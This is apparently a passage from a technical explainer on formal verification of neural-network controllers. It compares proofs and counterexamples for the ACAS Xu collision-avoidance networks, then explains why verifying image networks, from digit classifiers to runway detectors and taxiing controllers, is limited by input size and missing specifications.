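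For VCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, covering altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet and climb rates of up to 2,500 feet per minute either way. The table that the networks copy covers more than twice the range of both quantities. Encounters begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and another intruder may enter from above or below at any second. Intruders always fly level, and the researchers trained smaller networks without an input for the intruder's climb rate.

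Under these assumptions, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The set of reachable cells stops changing 29 seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened the limits on the pilot's acceleration. The proof still succeeded with 5 ft/s² of extra freedom in either direction, but the guaranteed vertical separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the minimum. The proof failed with 6 ft/s² of extra freedom.

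Even the loosened limits are tighter than those used to design the system. The design model lets a pilot under COC accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s², while the most permissive successful proof allows up to 8 ft/s². The design model can allow a very unlikely collision in exchange for fewer alerts, but a proof has to rule out every collision possible under its assumptions.

A delayed pilot response causes a different problem. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship rises past the intruder and the network now advises a climb, but the pilot is only beginning the earlier descent. With a delay of up to three seconds, repeated reversals like this made near mid-air collisions reachable. When the researchers added a rule that blocks a second reversal, the proof succeeded again.

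The proof for HCAS used 74.1 million cells covering distances of up to 50,000 feet and all headings. The speeds are fixed at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. In the basic proof, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly the prescribed rate or, under COC, not at all. Strong turns are at 3.5 degrees per second, within a design range of 2 to 4. The proof established a separation of at least 1,046 feet, but it failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary even slightly. With networks retrained to alert more readily, separation could still be proved when both aircraft deviated by 0.2 degrees per second.

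The 2019 proof depends on the small difference between the two speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, and they explain that an intruder with at least as much control as the ownship can chase it into a collision. The proof does not apply to the version of HCAS that Christensen and colleagues used, where the speeds are equal.

The proof also failed when sensor error was included, with the measured position allowed to be wrong by 5% of the distance. The network analysis became about a hundred times slower, and many cells permitted both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory, so the method could not rule out endless reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily.

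### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the 45 research networks themselves and allowed both speeds to take any value in the input box. They worked backwards from collisions because starting from every possible encounter would have produced too many cases.

They also changed the system slightly by rounding the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before the network runs. As in the grid tests of HCAS, the program then only has to run the network on a finite list of inputs.

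Suppose a collision state follows one second of a weak right turn. The program undoes that second of motion to get the exact set of states one second earlier. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that set and keeps those where the advisory is weak right. It repeats these steps for each earlier second. If no states remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

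The assumptions favour the system. Sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also flies straight when the advisory is COC. With a coarse grid, Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces, and the search usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided.

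The paper describes four such encounters:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Vertical situation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | same altitude | the ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but they come within 309 ft |
| 114 | 1,100 | same altitude | the ownship turns back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 s to loss of vertical separation | the ownship keeps turning right and ends 498.5 ft from the intruder |
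| 111 | 390 | same altitude | the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the first case, because the slow ownship would get its first advisory earlier. But the ownship flies more than 7,000 feet after that advisory, so a different turn might also have been enough. In the fourth case, the advice switches just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The intruder's bearing then jumps from −π to π, although its direction hardly changes, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision.

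In the first three cases, the intruder flies faster than the 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s) allowed by the standard's envelope. In the fourth, both aircraft fly at speeds within the envelope, so the finding does not depend on unrealistically fast aircraft. The third case is the weakest, because the aircraft violate the 500-foot limit by only 1.5 feet. It also switches between networks using a list of timings that has 50 seconds where the list in Julian and colleagues' compression study has 40. This difference does not affect the other three cases, which use only the networks for τ = 0.

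Such collisions are rare among random encounters. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about one collision per 88,000 runs. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. The intruder was flying at 928 ft/s or faster in every simulated collision, so these simulations would not have revealed the encounter at 390 ft/s. The starting states were spread evenly over the possible values, so these rates do not predict how often collisions would occur in real traffic.

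An intruder that turns is more dangerous than one that flies straight. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran a million simulations for each of several kinds of encounter. With all starting values free to vary and the aircraft at the same altitude, 8 runs in a million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with between 411 and 599 when it turned at a constant rate. (The paper's text gives the rates as collisions per million, but they must be percentages, as the table headings indicate, because a million runs cannot produce 0.0008 of a collision.) Sheikhi and Bak thought existing tools could not produce a full proof for the original networks.

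### Where the backward search did prove safety

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million cases and found no path to a collision. This speed range starts at 592 knots, so nearly all of it is above the standard's top speed.

They also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, as in the HCAS study, and again found no path to a collision. This took about a minute, compared with the 227 processor-hours that Julian and Kochenderfer needed to analyse the HCAS networks.

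Both results apply only to the system with rounded inputs, because the program never runs the networks on states between the grid points. The collisions are not limited to the rounded system, because Bak and Tran could replay each one without rounding.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between two checks. The search would often catch a similar encounter that began a fraction of a second earlier or later, but the proof does not cover the time between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend it to continuous time.

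### Ten starting areas and two tools

A proof for the original networks is easier if it covers fewer encounters. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) covers ten, including a head-on approach, tail chases and intruders closing from either side. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are used. Each encounter has fixed speeds and headings, and the ownship may start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet.

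They followed this whole area forward in time, with a new advisory every two seconds. Different parts of the area can receive different advisories, so the set of possible positions keeps splitting. In an example with two possible advisories at each step, trying every advisory on every set would produce 781,250 sets after ten steps. Recording which advisory belongs to which set reduces this to 512.

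Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each proved all ten encounters safe. An earlier method based on symbolic intervals could verify only 75% of the area in encounters where the intruder came from the side. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 39 hours. The paper describes this difference as about four orders of magnitude, but 39 hours is about 800 times as long as 172 seconds.

In two of the ten encounters, the tools gave different advisories at one step, and in one of these their simulated positions differed by up to about 1,100 feet. Both tools still found every path safe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect small differences in how the tools calculate the motion. Near a boundary between advisories, a tiny numerical difference can change the advisory and alter the rest of the encounter.

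Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the ten encounters do not cover the state space. Christensen and colleagues cite the comparison for the conclusion that no existing tool is both complete and scalable.

### Safe regions derived from physics

Another approach is to first work out when an advisory is safe, independently of any table or network. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the ownship is told to climb at 25 ft/s (1,500 feet per minute). If it accelerates at 8.33 ft/s², it reaches that rate after 3 seconds, having climbed 37.5 feet. The remaining 62.5 feet needed for a 100-foot separation take another 2.5 seconds. In this simplified case, the advisory is safe if the aircraft are at least 5.5 seconds from losing horizontal separation. If the intruder starts 50 feet above the ownship, the ownship needs 7.5 seconds.

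The set of states in which an advisory is safe is its *safe region*. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, derived such regions for the vertical advisories of the table-based ACAS X and proved them correct with a theorem prover. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses this proof as a case study, gives the theorem in the following form, here with L for the safe region:

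(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The left side gives the starting conditions, including that the current advisory is safe. In each round, the system either gives a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the old one (skip), the pilot sets the acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion, no collision, holds after every possible run. The 2026 paper shows how a proof that defines L in terms of all future times can be carried over to an explicit formula for L.

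These regions provide a specification that does not assume the table is right. When Jeannin and colleagues compared them with the version of ACAS X then under development, they found advisories that conflicted with the theorem. Checking a network's agreement with the table could never reveal such a conflict. Under their first regions, an advisory counts as safe only if it remains safe without any later correction, so a conflict does not by itself prove that a collision would follow. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) extends the analysis to later advisories.

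The regions can also serve as properties for a network verifier, but their boundaries are curved and most verifiers accept only straight ones. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues approximated the curves with straight segments and used Reluplex to search for unsafe advisories. They found thousands of counterexamples in networks trained on a made-up policy.

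### Proofs without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the safe regions to prove safety for an unlimited time. The theorem above is written in differential dynamic logic, which can be used to reason about decisions and continuous motion together. The physics proof provides an *invariant*, a set of collision-free states that the aircraft cannot leave as long as every advisory is permitted. The network verifier then only has to show that the network gives a permitted advisory at every state in the invariant. If it does, aircraft that start in the invariant will not collide, however long the encounter lasts.

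The program approximates the curved boundaries with straight pieces and passes the resulting questions to nnenum. It then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. A simple expansion of the aircraft problem could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, but the program needed about 19,000.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to VCAS with a level intruder, altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They ignored COC advisories, as Jeannin and colleagues had done. Of the eight networks for a previous advisory other than COC, they proved only the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks safe. The other six gave unsafe advisories. In one example, the network advises a descent just after a climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When they also let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found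 counterexamples for the two networks that had been proved safe with a level intruder.

This result and the VCAS proof of 2019 can both be true, because they cover different networks and different states. Teuber and colleagues tested larger networks, with six layers of 45 units instead of five layers of 25, and considered every state in the invariant. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only states that an encounter can reach when the network advises the pilot from the start, so a network that passes their check could still give bad advice in states that its earlier advice always avoids.

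*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives a probabilistic guarantee for VCAS-type networks instead of a yes-or-no result. The guarantee is only as reliable as its model of how likely the aircraft are to accelerate in different ways.

### How "proved" and "unsafe" can both be true

The studies differ in which encounters they cover and what they leave out:

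| Study | Starting states | Restrictions | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, VCAS | all within the grid | level intruder, no sensor error | 5.5 processor-hours for the network analysis | proved; with pilot delay, only after limiting reversals |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HCAS | all within the grid | one pair of speeds, no delay | 227 processor-hours for the network analysis | proved without sensor error; not proved with it |
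| Bak and Tran, all speeds | all beyond 60,760 ft | straight intruder, no sensor error or delay | usually under a minute | collisions with the original networks |
| Bak and Tran, fast ownship | all beyond 60,760 ft | as above, ownship at 1,000 ft/s or more | 32 minutes | proved for rounded inputs |
| Bak and Tran, fixed speeds | all beyond 60,760 ft | as above, 200 and 185 ft/s | 61 seconds | proved for rounded inputs |
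| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ten small areas | fixed speeds and headings, same altitude, no sensor error or delay | 172 seconds or 39 hours per encounter | proved |
| Teuber and colleagues | every state in the invariant | level intruder, no COC advisories, no sensor error | 0.3 to 5.5 hours per network | 2 of 8 networks proved |

Only Bak and Tran's first search covers all starting states and all speeds of the 45 research networks, and it found collisions. Adding sensor error or delay to the model would not remove those collisions, because a real system must also handle the case of perfect sensing and an immediate response.

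This result does not invalidate the 2017 proofs, which concern single advisories in small regions. In the encounter where the ownship turns into the intruder's path, none of the 62 states lies in the region of any of the ten properties, so proving all ten for every network they apply to would not have ruled out this collision.

The closed-loop proofs are also consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. The HCAS proof covers different networks and an ownship slightly faster than the intruder. The ten encounters of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues involve the same networks as Bak and Tran's, but the intruder is never more than three times as fast as the ownship. It exceeds that ratio in three of Bak and Tran's four collisions.

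"Unsafe" here describes the early prototype's networks, not the standardised system. Bak and Tran did not replay the collisions with the table that the networks were trained to copy, so their results don't show whether the compression introduced the fault or the table already had it. The network is the likelier cause of the collision where the bearing jumps from −π to π, since both values mean the same direction and a table would presumably hold the same scores for both.

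## Why splitting cannot cover the pixel space of an image network

Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal, the verifier that splits input boxes, on a *perception network*, a network whose input is raw sensor data such as a camera image. This network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has five. It has two hidden layers of 512 units and classifies 98.28% of the test images correctly.

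ReluVal proved properties of whole regions of encounters for ACAS Xu, but Wang and colleagues proved only local robustness for the digits. Local robustness means that the label of a given test image stays the same if each pixel changes by at most a few grey levels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The proof succeeded for 956 of 1,000 random test images when each pixel could change by at most 1 grey level, and for 721 when the limit was 2.

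The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 39.4% on 5,000 test images at a radius of 5, which looks too high. The evaluation describes 1,000 images tested at radii from 1 to 5, with a success rate that drops quickly towards zero as the radius grows. That makes 5,000 checks, and 39.4% of them is 1,970. The first two radii account for 1,677 successes, which would leave 293 for the other three. If the figure was calculated this way, fewer than 100 of the 1,000 images passed at a radius of 5.

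### What a proof around one digit leaves out

A pixel can take at most 11 whole-number values within 5 grey levels of its original value. The neighbourhood of one 784-pixel image contains up to 11⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁸¹⁶, nearly all of which look the same to a person. The whole pixel space contains 256⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, so a proof about one neighbourhood covers at most a fraction of 10⁻¹⁰⁷¹ of it.

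Ordinary changes to a digit fall outside the neighbourhood. If a white stroke moves one pixel to the right, pixels along its edges change by up to 255 levels, about fifty times the permitted amount. A slight rotation or a thicker pen has a similar effect.

Local robustness also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network labels a 7 as a 1, a proof may show that it gives every nearby image the same wrong label. Local robustness doesn't help with images that contain no digit either, since the network always outputs one of ten digits, even for a photograph of a cat.

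With 956 successes among 1,000 random images, we can be fairly confident that the network is robust at a radius of 1 for at least 94% of images from the same source. This is useful, but it is an estimate about a population of images.

### Too many boxes

Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network and 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for the digit network. A computer checking a billion billion boxes per second would need about 10²¹⁰ years to check all the digit network's boxes. For a 256 by 256 colour image, which has 196,608 inputs, the number of boxes has more than 59,000 digits.

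This count assumes a uniform grid, and a verifier may need far fewer boxes. If the output were the sum of the pixels, symbolic intervals would give its exact range without any splitting. But when the bounds are too loose, splitting the range of one pixel usually helps very little, because the other 783 keep their full range. The error bound behind ReluVal depends on the widest input range, so if all the ranges are equally wide, the bound doesn't improve until the verifier has split every one.

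Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that input splitting becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Their new verifier, Neurify, splits on hidden units instead, as Reluplex does, but first computes tighter bounds. Suppose a ReLU's incoming sum s can range from a negative value l to a positive value u. ReluVal replaces the upper bound on the unit's output with the constant u. Neurify keeps a formula on both sides:

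u/(u − l) · s ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u/(u − l) · (s − l).

For the earlier toy network, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with x from −1 to 1, the upper bounds on the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. They add up to 1, the true maximum, whereas ReluVal's bound without splitting was 2.

If the bounds are still too loose, Neurify proceeds as follows:

1. A linear solver looks for an input that would violate the property according to the bounds. If there is none, the property holds.
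2. If the solver finds a candidate, Neurify runs the real network on it. A real violation ends the search.
3. If the candidate is a false alarm, Neurify picks an undecided unit with a strong influence on the output and treats the cases s > 0 and s ≤ 0 separately. Both cases go back to step 1.

Each split fixes one unit as active or inactive, however many pixels the image has. On average, Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

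The method relies on having few undecided units, meaning units that could be either active or inactive over the given input range. Wang and colleagues observe that usually only a small proportion of units are undecided. That is plausible within a few grey levels of one image. Over the whole pixel space, most units would probably be undecided, and the 1,024 hidden units of the digit network allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ cases, or about 10³⁰⁸. Splitting on units is therefore practical for local proofs about images, but not for a proof over the whole pixel space.

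### The number of inputs and the size of the network

The digit network has about 670,000 parameters, 50 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, so its size as well as its inputs could explain ReluVal's weaker results on it. The 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included tests that help separate these two effects.

One set of tests uses networks with only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters. The property covers the whole input box, with both inputs running from −2 to 2, and Ladner and colleagues report that five tools solved all 32 tests. Another set uses small vision transformers, image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and at most 76,000 parameters, almost 900 times fewer than the largest two-input network. Each pixel can change by only one grey level, yet the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 123 of the 200 tests.

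The networks in this comparison differ in more than their number of inputs. Many weights in the two-input networks are zero, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Still, the comparison shows that a large network with few inputs is not necessarily hard to verify over a whole box.

In a third set, cersyve, tools must prove or refute properties over the entire bounded state space of control systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 tests, proving six properties and refuting six. The researchers who proposed it contrast it with most other benchmarks, which cover small neighbourhoods of data samples or, like ACAS Xu, part of the state space.

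### No formula for the images a camera can record

Like an ACAS Xu input box, the pixel space has exact boundaries, since every value lies between 0 and 255. But most combinations of a distance, two angles and two speeds describe an encounter that could happen, while most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. The images a camera could record are a tiny part of the pixel space, and no known formula separates them from the rest.

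The operating envelope of a landing system is easy to describe in words, such as daytime approaches to certain runways in certain weather, but a verifier needs it as constraints on pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, call the lack of a mathematical model connecting the aircraft's position to the camera image a central challenge. They build such a model from the geometry of a camera and attach it to the front of the network. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as its input, so it has few inputs, like the ACAS Xu networks. The proof covers the images that the camera model produces, which include rain, glare or a truck on the runway only if someone has modelled them.

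Requiring local robustness everywhere in the pixel space would not avoid the problem, because no useful network can satisfy that requirement. If a photograph with a runway is gradually blended into one without, every blend lies in the pixel space, and the network has to change its answer somewhere along the way. Two almost identical images then get different labels. An ACAS Xu network also has to switch advisories somewhere, but the lookup table shows roughly where, whereas nobody can say which blend should count as the last one with a runway.

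### No table of correct answers

The requirements for ACAS Xu came from handwritten properties, the lookup table and the physics of safe regions. All of them define acceptable advisories in terms of measured quantities such as distance and speed. No equation or table defines which arrays of pixels contain a runway or a pedestrian. If one did, there would be much less reason to train a network on examples.

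*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveys the kinds of properties that researchers have stated for neural networks, and argues that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. Local robustness needs very little specification. A person labels one image, and the property extends that label to slightly altered versions of the image, on the assumption that such small changes cannot alter what it shows.

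*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) gives an example of a precise definition. It uses LARD, a collection of aerial images for detecting runways during landing. An image counts as positive if the runway takes up more than 25 pixels and as negative if it takes up less than one. The researchers left out images in between to separate the two classes more clearly.

The rule is exact, but it works only because the data set records where the runway is. An arbitrary array of pixels comes with no such record, so a verifier cannot count the runway pixels in it. The rule also sets no requirement for runways of 1 to 25 pixels, which are presumably the most distant.

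### What a much faster solver would change

If a solver could instantly decide any question about a network over any box, researchers could use it to compare all 45 ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table over their full input boxes in an afternoon. They would have a definite question to ask once they had decided how to read the table between grid points.

For the digit network, the solver could search the entire pixel space, so the number of inputs would no longer matter. It would always find neighbouring images with different labels, but to find wrong labels it would need a definition of "wrong".

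The missing specification is a more basic problem than the missing boundary. If engineers had the correct answer for every array of pixels but no way to recognise realistic images, the solver would report many errors on static that no camera will ever record, and they would have to sort through them. But if the solver found no errors, that result would hold for real images too. If engineers instead had an exact boundary around the realistic images but no correct answers, the solver could check whether the network's answers are consistent, for example when the light changes, but not whether they are right.

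A simulator can help with both problems, because it renders each image from a description that includes the runway's position. But a proof that uses the simulator covers only simulated images, a limitation it shares with proofs that use image generators.

### Image verification in 2026

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets of vision tests from the 2026 competition. "Open" means α,β-CROWN neither proved the property nor found a counterexample in time.

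| Test set | Inputs | Parameters | Permitted change | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | size not given | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | size not given | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, larger photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | from one pixel to all pixels, size not given | 18 | 0 | 0 |
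| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1 grey level | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO, object detection | 8,112 | not clear | size not given | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Local proofs now reach networks with more than a hundred million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has.

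The success rates don't show how robust typical image networks are, because the organisers of several sets chose images for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed images whose robustness a basic method could prove. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. This second filter makes false proofs hard to detect. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tests, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, so its result needs independent confirmation.

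More representative figures come from a set of tests on networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the tests were chosen, α,β-CROWN was run on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. One network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and 66.04% were both correct and provably robust at a radius of 2 grey levels. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 8, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%, so the wider guarantee came with a large loss of accuracy. About 5% of the 60,000 checks reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds without finishing.

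MetaRoom is closer to a physical requirement, because the permitted change is a camera movement. But the movements are on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. A camera moving at one metre per second covers 0.01 mm in ten microseconds.

The YOLO tests set a loose requirement for object detection. The network proposes five boxes for each of 169 cells in the image, and it passes if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A system that steers by the result would also need the box to be in the right place.

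### Runway detection for landing

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, sets a stricter requirement. Its network draws a box around the runway during landing, so that a later stage can work out the aircraft's position. For every permitted change to the image, the box must have an *intersection over union* of at least 0.5. This score is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together. If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the score is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14.

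An existing verifier first computes a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. The new part of the method turns these ranges into a guaranteed score. Suppose the correct box is a square with sides of 10, and each predicted coordinate may be off by up to 1 in either direction. The predicted area then ranges from 64 to 144 and the shared area from 64 to 100. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest shared area with the largest total area:

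64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36.

This is too low to prove the property. But when the shared area is 64, the predicted box is the small one inside the correct box, so the score is 64/100 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues show that the score rises whenever a coordinate moves closer to its correct value, whatever the others are. The lowest score therefore occurs when every coordinate is at one end of its range, so only 16 combinations need checking. The minimum here is 0.64, and the property holds.

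They applied this to 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. Each image has 256 by 256 colour pixels, and the correct boxes cover 70 to 706 of them. The network has about 16.9 million parameters, calculated from the listed layer sizes.

The tests allow independent noise of up to 0.002 in each pixel value, a uniform brightness change of up to 0.02 and a contrast change of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is about half the smallest step between grey levels in an ordinary digital image, and the brightness change is about five steps.

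A successful proof therefore covers slight variations of one picture of one airport. The correct box comes from the data set, and Cohen and colleagues assume that it stays correct under these variations. This defines the correct output for the 40 images and slight variations of them. For a picture taken a few metres further along the approach, the property would need a new image and a new correct box.

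### Changes with few parameters

A verifier can cover a much wider range of brightness changes than of pixel noise. A brightness change adds the same amount α to every pixel, so only α varies, however many pixels the image has. A verifier can put a layer in front of the network that adds α to the original image, and the combined network then has a single input. Cutting a range of −50 to 50 grey levels into 1,000 pieces, each a tenth of a level wide, would cover every value in the range. Neurify uses a similar idea for brightness and contrast. It halves the ranges of all pixels together, which gives two pieces instead of 2⁷⁸⁴.

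Rotation, blur and a change of viewpoint also have few parameters. Splitting each of three parameters into 100 parts gives a million boxes, which is manageable. The pixels depend on these parameters in a more complicated way than on brightness, so the verifier also has to bound how much each pixel can change within a box. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* deals with how the image of a flat surface, such as a runway, changes with camera position. It shrinks the runway network's images to 32 by 32 pixels to keep the network small enough for current verifiers.

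Real disturbances often occur together. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tests combinations of brightness changes and noise. Noise can differ from pixel to pixel, so adding it makes every pixel a separate input again. The noise has to stay small for the proof to succeed.

These methods can cover every value of the chosen parameters, which is an advantage over checking a small neighbourhood in pixel space. But the formula still contains x₀, so the result applies only to altered versions of that one image. For example, brightening a picture of Reykjavík in clear weather never produces fog, another airport or a vehicle on the runway.

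Collecting more pictures does not easily solve this. A camera's position and orientation have six dimensions, so 100 steps in each would require 10¹² pictures of one runway in one kind of light. The regions covered by the proofs around neighbouring pictures would also have to overlap to leave no gaps.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the inside of the network, so it works for very large ones. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) developed a widely used version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, the majority label stays the same within a distance of

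R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The method works because a small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. If the network gives 90% of the copies the same label, it must still give that label to most noisy copies of a slightly changed image, regardless of how the network works internally.

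Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained correct and certified labels at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each image has 150,528 pixel values. A radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by 127 levels, but if all the values change equally, each can change by only a third of a level.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the system must use that vote in operation instead of running the network once. The guarantee is also statistical, because the program estimates p from a sample. In their experiments, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

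Each certificate belongs to one image, just as a local proof does. A system could compute a new certificate for every image as it arrives, which would remove the dependence on a test set chosen in advance. But with 100,000 copies, this would be very slow for a live camera, and it would give no assurance before the flight about the images the camera will record. The certificate would also show only that nearby images get the same label, so it can be valid even when the network misses a runway.

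## A taxiing aircraft's camera: covering the images a generator can produce

A verifier can cover every brightness level of one photograph, but each new photograph needs its own proof. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, removed the need for a fixed photograph. (This Katz is not the first author of *Reluplex*.) They trained one network to generate the image a camera would capture from a given position, placed it in front of the network that steers the aircraft, and verified the two as a single network. That network has four bounded inputs, one fewer than an ACAS Xu network.

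### From a position to a picture

The controller's task is to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Two variables describe the aircraft's state: p, its distance from the line in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the line. The controller receives only a camera picture. It estimates p and θ from the picture and sets the steering angle to

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where the hats mark estimates.

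A *generator* works in the opposite direction and turns a state into a picture. The state alone does not determine the picture, because the light and the look of the pavement can change while the aircraft stays where it is. The generator therefore also takes extra numbers, called *latent inputs*, which nobody assigns a meaning. It is trained to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from the camera's, and during training the latent inputs come to control whatever varies between pictures taken from the same position.

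Consider a made-up camera with two pixels. Its generator has one state variable p and one latent input z:

left pixel = z + p, right pixel = z − p.

Here z acts as brightness. A controller that computes half the difference between the pixels gets exactly p, whatever z is. One can prove this for all p and z at once, without listing any images.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, who later repeated the taxiing study, describe how its designers kept the real problem small. They shrank the camera's colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cuts 216,000 values to 128. They also replaced their first generator with a smaller one that imitates it. Generator and controller together have eight layers and these inputs:

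| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre line, p | −11 to 11 m |
| Heading angle, θ | −30 to 30 degrees |
| Two latent inputs | −0.8 to 0.8 each |

In the combined network, the 128 pixel values are now the output of an inner layer, so the verifier never has to split their ranges.

### What the proof covers

The proof then follows the aircraft from cell to cell, as the HCAS proof did. The plane of p and θ is divided into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47 degrees. Each step lasts one second, the time between two steering commands. The bounds on the steering angle hold for all values of the latent inputs.

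The aircraft moves only a little in that second. If it is 5 m from the line and parallel to it, and the controller estimates its distance and heading correctly, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees. At 5 m/s, with 5 m between the front and back wheels, the aircraft turns 3.7 degrees towards the line within a second and moves about 15 cm closer. That is less than the width of a cell, so small errors in the bounds matter.

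The verifier never splits the latent range, and it allows any values in that range at every step. The proof therefore covers cases where the light changes completely from one second to the next, which is more variation than a real taxiway would have.

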